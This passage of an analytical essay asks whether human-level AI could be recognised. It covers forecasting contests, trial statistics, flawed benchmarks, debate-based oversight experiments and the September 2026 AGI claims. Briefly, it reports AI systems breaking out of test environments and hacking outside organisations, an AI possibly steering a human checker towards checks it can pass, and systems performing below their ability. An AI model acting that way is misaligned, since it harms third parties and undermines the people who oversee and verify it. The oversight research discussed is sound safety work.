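100 × ln(*p*(bots) / *p*(professionals))

If the professionals said 61 per cent and the bots said 50, for example, the bots would score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives their average score for each season:

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
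|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals' lead fell from 20 points to a statistical tie in about a year. That doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The spring results were consistent with the bots being anywhere from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 points ahead, and in summer four individual professionals still ranked above every bot.

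Other contests support the same conclusion. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In another contest, AIs have probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

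Some forecasts can't be checked against events, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses questions such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Whichever party wins, nobody can see what would have happened if it had lost. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there thought it was still worse at them than the top superforecasters. So the evidence that AI has caught up covers the forecasts that are easiest to check, which are often not the ones a government most needs.

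### Why a better counsellor is hard to spot

An AI that was slightly better than human counsellors would be much harder to recognise than a better Go player. Clients take months to recover, and their recovery also depends on their jobs, their families and luck. Researchers mostly measure recovery by asking the clients. A client also can't repeat the same year with another counsellor to find out how she would have done.

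Statistics can make up for this if there are enough clients. Let *d* be the difference in average improvement between the AI's clients and the human counsellors' clients, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of clients they need in each group is then

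*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages.

| Difference (*d*) | Clients needed per group | Chance that a random client of the better counsellor improves more than one of the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 60 | 64% |
| 0.2 | about 390 | 56% |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | 53% |

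No client or clinic could see a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between an AI and human counsellors unaided. A counsellor who takes on 60 new clients a year would need six and a half years to see 390. If a clinic compared 40 clients of an AI that was better by this much with 40 clients of its human counsellors, it would detect the difference only about one time in seven, and about one time in five the human counsellors' clients would come out ahead.

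Such a difference could still matter a lot. Suppose a national service treats 100,000 people a year and half of them recover. If their improvement is normally distributed, an extra 0.1 standard deviations of improvement for each patient would mean about 4,000 more recoveries a year, but nobody could identify the people who would otherwise have stayed ill.

The same arithmetic limits the forecasting contests. Judging by how much scores varied between questions in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions, not 99, for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true lead of 1.25 points. (Both teams answer the same questions, so the formula uses 7.85 instead of 15.7.) But bots can answer hundreds of questions in a season, while recruiting clients for a counselling trial may take years.

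Experts' opinions of an AI counsellor's sessions can't fully replace results. If the AI says something that a senior counsellor finds odd, it may be a mistake, or it may be a good choice that the expert doesn't recognise, like AlphaGo's strange move. In Go, the result of the game helps show which it was.

### Tests that score too low or too high

A benchmark looks like a cheap way to check ability, but it can hide how good a system is. If two systems both answer every question correctly, the test can't show which is better or by how much. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that 29 were highly "saturated", meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to rank them reliably. They calculate a saturation index

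*S* = exp(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. They call saturation high if *S* is at least 0.7, which requires the gap to be less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The figure of 29 depends on a debatable way of calculating error. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. With the usual formula, fewer benchmarks would count as saturated. They also found that keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

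Faulty questions lower the score that a perfect system can get. If a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a system that is always right scores 90 per cent, and the examiners may think it still has something to learn. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists investigate why leading models did badly on six physics benchmarks. On three of these, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and blamed the model for only four. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the key had (√6/18)*P*. These are equal, but the grading software gave the model no marks.

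After the physicists corrected the grading and repaired or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. That rise partly reflects which questions remained, because the test shrank from 202 questions to 116. The physicists had also checked only questions the model kept failing, so they would have missed any where it matched a wrong answer key. CritPt, a set of research-level problems, provides better evidence. The model's published score on CritPt was 32.3 per cent, but on the 56 problems the physicists audited, it scored 82.6 per cent when graded against their own solutions, with the original wording of the questions.

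Scores can also be too high because answers leak into the text that models learn from. SWE-bench Verified was once the standard test of whether AI can fix bugs in real software. Its 500 tasks come from public projects, where anyone can read the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models tested, each from a different company, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

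The same benchmark also understated ability. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, such as tests that rejected correct fixes for not using a function name the task never mentioned. These faulty tasks, about 82 in all, made up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a system that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84 per cent, however good it was. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, and nobody could tell from the score how much of it was due to skill and how much to memory. OpenAI no longer reports results on the benchmark.

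Forecasting contests avoid much of this. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet, and the organisers can always ask harder questions (Metaculus, 2026).

A poor set-up can hide ability too. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on the same games with two different harnesses. A system may also perform below its ability.

### Judging with help

When people can't check an answer themselves, they might be able to check it with help from other AIs. Researchers call the problem of checking such answers scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its proponents hope that each AI will expose mistakes in the other's case that the person would have missed.

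*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, didn't help. Accuracy was 51.3 per cent before the conversation and 48.8 per cent after it.

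These results are modest. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates, so 57.6 per cent is consistent with a true accuracy of about 47 to 68 per cent. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it isn't clear that it made the judges more accurate than a coin toss. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident judges.

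The questions were beyond the participants' knowledge, but the researchers had to know the answers in order to score the results. An experiment like this can't directly show that debate would work for a question no person can answer.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, but debate helped these judges less consistently. Of five commercial models that judged without any planted belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one AI solved a programming or logic problem, an AI critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and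 the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

A good critic can make checking easier. It is hard to tell whether a long program always works, but if the critic names one input on which it fails, the judge only has to check that case. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and people might not behave like AI judges.

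*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models mathematically how a person might question an AI and check its claims over several rounds. It limits the chance that a false claim survives, based on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these happen at most 30 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively, a false claim has at most a 0.4 probability of surviving one round and at most 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, of surviving five. But the two error rates have to stay within these limits in every round, whatever has come before, and an AI whose answers influence the next question may steer the person towards checks it can pass.

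Assisted judging has had some success in limited experiments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these methods in production. In counselling, they could help with the parts of a session that a supervisor can check. For example, a critic might point out that a client mentioned giving away her dog, a possible warning sign of suicide, and that the AI counsellor didn't ask why. The supervisor could confirm that in the transcript within a minute. But neither the critic nor the supervisor could confirm that a different approach would have left the client happier a year later. Researchers would still need hundreds of clients to find out which approach works better on average.

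## Would the world notice that human-level AI had arrived?

No clinical trial could settle whether AI as a whole has reached human level, and nobody is responsible for announcing it. In September 2026 several prominent people announced that it had, and the response gives some idea of how the world might react if human-level AI really did arrive.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Information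 Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang had already declared AGI twice, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he used the term to mean an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars, and he said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build Nvidia (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*).

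Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, so Huang gains from the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose someone in his position would be 90 per cent likely to announce AGI if it existed and 60 per cent likely if it didn't. The announcement then multiplies the odds that AGI exists by 1.5, so a listener who had thought this 10 per cent likely should now think it only about 14 per cent likely.

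Most outside experts whom reporters asked disagreed with Brockman and Huang. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict. The research firm Forrester was an exception. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* scores Astra on learning, collaboration and tool-building, criteria the firm had published in August 2025, and finds that it has reached the first of four stages. But a system at that stage works within one field under close supervision, so it could be well short of human-level AI.

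AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that none is generally accepted. For some, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. It also notes that AGI Society found no comparable test for some abilities, which doesn't mean that Astra lacks them.

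One of the tests in the comparison comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and accepted that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; do much the same for a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
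| Human expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people | Write a Pulitzer-standard book; write an Oscar-standard screenplay; make a Nobel-standard discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can't do eight of these by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage needs at least a 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent, chance of success to break even.

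The threshold is well above the ability of an ordinary person. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have completed only six tasks, so it would still need two of the four that almost no human can do. In a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said at Astra's launch that he knew of no AI that had done any of the ten. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Astra soon turned the Navier–Stokes proof into a checkable form, which is a promising sign for the last task, but the test suggested in the bet requires success on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

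### Does success stop counting?

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding an achievement as intelligent once a machine manages it. People often credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If human-level AI arrived one ability at a time, a strong enough AI effect could lead people to dismiss each ability in turn.

People already seem to take for granted that AI can talk like a human, though for decades passing for human was the best-known test of machine intelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer mentions in passing that AI learned to talk like a human long ago, then asks whether AGI requires a system that keeps learning.

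Some early tests of machine intelligence were poor measures. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion but couldn't do anything else. It was reasonable to conclude that Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, and people who did so weren't unfairly changing the standard for intelligence.

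The two are easier to tell apart if people say beforehand what a test would prove. According to Live Science, ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its mind when it refused to call Astra AGI. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to define AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult and then switching to the ten harder tasks. That seems unfair, because Marcus published the tasks about ten months before the definition. Forrester is more convincing when it says that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

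Definitions of human-level AI have also become easier to meet. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that most of the field adopted narrower definitions when progress in robotics fell behind. Marcus and Brundage likewise left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI that met today's definitions might therefore disappoint someone who had learned an older one that included physical tasks.

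### No agreed moment

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't expect a clear signal that AGI is near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When they sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10 per cent did. These students saw that the others were calm and concluded that nothing was wrong.

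Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gives people evidence of a fire and also lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought no event before AGI itself would do this, because after each advance respectable people could still say that AGI was decades away. Even the people doing the work can be badly wrong about how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Some eminent people were still calling it impossible four years after that flight.

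Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thinks the model that crosses most people's threshold may be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend into growth that is already under way, so people may be unable to find a turning point even afterwards.

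Gradual progress would spread out the recognition even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose people's thresholds for AGI lie on a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and AI's ability rises by *v* points a year. The share of people who say that AGI is here then goes from 16 to 84 per cent in

2σ / *v* years

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' 100-point scale, a rise of roughly 12 points a year. Nobody has measured σ, but if it were 10 points, the change would take about 20 months at that rate and nearly seven years at 3 points a year. In the slower case, the early and late groups might hardly remember that they were arguing about the same thing.

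Uneven progress makes human-level AI harder to notice. Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* earlier in 2026 that AI was superhuman at some mental tasks and still worse than almost everyone at others. Someone who waits for the last weakness to disappear will recognise human-level AI only when it is already far beyond people at nearly everything else.

Events since 2017 count against part of Yudkowsky's argument. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, people could worry about AI without looking foolish. In 2026 AI systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and newspapers around the world covered it. Governments have also acted on slow dangers without any alarm, as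 when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Even so, people can disagree about what a dramatic event meant. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited the hacking as a sign that AI may have passed the point where people can predict its progress. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetence, because the laboratory hadn't sealed off its test environment properly. Both could be right, since that failure doesn't explain how the system got past several other barriers. People could also notice that a system is dangerous without recognising that AI has reached human level, because a system could be dangerous long before it could do a counsellor's job.

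### Models the public hasn't seen

Human-level AI could also exist for a while inside a laboratory before the public knew about it. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by about August 2022 and released it the following March. In between, the company launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. It amazed people, but OpenAI's staff, who had been using GPT-4, could see only its flaws.

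A delay of six months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, six months is one and a half doublings, so the hidden model could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the public one (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). The delays may also get longer. Altman told Axios (2026) that he expects progress on safety to set the pace of releases from now on, and OpenAI has already restricted Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users.

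Secrecy on this scale has worked before: most people learned that atomic bombs existed from the news about Hiroshima. But the Manhattan Project was a wartime military programme, whereas AI companies need customers and investors, so they have good reason to show off what they build. OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof by its stronger internal model within days of Astra's launch. The public learned of another unreleased OpenAI model because it hacked another company, Hugging Face. Outside evaluators now work inside some laboratories, although the companies can remove parts of the evaluators' reports. A gap of several months between the arrival of human-level AI and the public finding out is therefore quite likely, but it would be hard to hide such an AI for years, especially if a company put it to work.

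### Jobs and interest rates

If AI could do most people's work, employment figures should eventually show it, though that may take a long time. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new tool, and people may still have to supervise it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to sit with it for three hours.

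Call centres are a good place to look for early effects, because the work is mostly conversation. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Yet in the Philippines, a major hub for this work, the industry association says contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

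How much of the fall AI caused depends on what would have happened without it. If employment would otherwise have kept growing by 2 per cent a year, it would now be about 5.6 per cent above its 2023 level, and the shortfall is over 10 per cent. If it would have stayed flat, the shortfall is 5.3 per cent. If better websites and tighter budgets would have cut employment by 5 per cent anyway, AI explains almost none of the fall. Researchers can estimate AI's effect by comparing countries or companies that adopted chatbots at different times, but companies that adopted them early may already have been planning to cut staff.

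Employment can also fall only slightly when the work has changed a lot, so someone who looked only at employment could miss the change. Suppose chatbots take over 30 per cent of calls, but customers call 35 per cent more often because the service is quick and cheap. People then handle 0.7 × 1.35 = 0.945 times as many calls as before, a fall of only 5.5 per cent.

Financial markets ought to react sooner than employers, because investors try to anticipate change. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent. Halperin thinks shares are a poor guide, since AGI could arrive and competition could still keep AI companies' profits low. He prefers real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer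 them more. In the standard economic model, the real rate is

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

where *g* is expected growth, ρ measures how impatient people are and θ how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb takes θ to be about 1. If investors came to expect growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2, real rates should therefore rise by about 8 percentage points.

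Nothing like that happened after Astra. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields on US government bonds have fallen by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases. Halperin suggests that investors had hoped for more from the models. Investors may also have been frightened, since nervous investors buy government bonds, which lowers yields too. Interest rates reflect what investors believe, so they can't show that human-level AI has arrived if investors haven't noticed it.

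### What the public believes

Few people are watching for AGI by name, though they can notice what AI does without knowing the term. Todd estimates that only 10 per cent of the public know what AGI stands for, and even at the largest AI conference the share seemed to be about 70 per cent.

Anthropic surveyed its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The staff figure is not a neutral expert forecast, because people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the company benefits if others share their view. The agreement about the present is more surprising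 and suggests that ordinary people weren't far behind insiders in noticing AI's abilities, at least those of models they could use. Both groups answered before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof.

Independent polls are more mixed. In a Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 79 per cent of AI experts thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 per cent of the public thought they did so themselves. Much of this AI runs in the background, for example in spam filters and recommendations, so people can use it all day without realising.

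Some people also see more in AI than most experts do, and if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, they would say they had known about it for years. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

Expectations about the economy are modest by comparison. Halperin helped to run a survey of several groups, from ordinary people to AI researchers, and most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. After ten years that would make the economy about 5 per cent larger, which is a lot of money but much less than one would expect if machines could do nearly all mental work. The researchers may have doubted that such AI was coming soon, or they may have expected companies to be slow to use it.

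### Not knowing, not agreeing and not reacting

"The world didn't notice" could mean that people don't know what AI can do, that they know but disagree about whether to call it human-level, or that they agree it is human-level and carry on as before. Similarly, a student in the smoke experiment might not see the smoke, might wonder whether it is only steam, or might be sure there is a fire and stay seated.

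The argument over Astra was mainly about what counts as human-level AI. Brockman, Walsh and Forrester all had the same published scores, and more testing would not have reconciled them, because Forrester would accept a system that works under supervision, while Walsh wants one that matches every human mental ability. The argument was also partly due to ignorance, since outsiders couldn't examine the stronger internal model.

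The claim that nobody reacted is harder to defend. Brockman said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on securing its own systems. Investors and employers have changed their behaviour less, which is reasonable if they believe human-level AI hasn't arrived. On most definitions it hadn't, so the reaction in September 2026 shows how people respond to a disputed claim. They might respond differently to a system that met every definition.

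Each definition would require its own evidence:

| Definition | What would count as arrival | Why people might still miss it or dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AI does most kinds of paid work better than people, without someone directing it | Employers may be slow to use it, and people disagree about which work to count |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | AI equals the median skilled adult on most tasks in a broad test | It could still fail at things a child can do |
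| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AI gets full marks on all ten abilities | Faulty test questions could keep the score below 100 |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | AI passes thousands of ordinary tasks, and a team can't find one it fails | The search takes a month or two, and a better team might have found something |
| Hassabis's full human range | AI matches the greatest human achievements, for example by deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Later physics could leak into the training data |
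| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Judges accept that AI can do eight of the ten tasks | Critics disagree about what deserves a Pulitzer |

The table omits employment and interest rates because, under any of these definitions, they would change after human-level AI arrived, perhaps years after, and could also change for other reasons. Of the six, only the bet has both a deadline and a plan for judges. The judges may take months to decide, so a verdict on the AI of December 2027 might not come until mid-2028, when developers will probably have replaced those systems.
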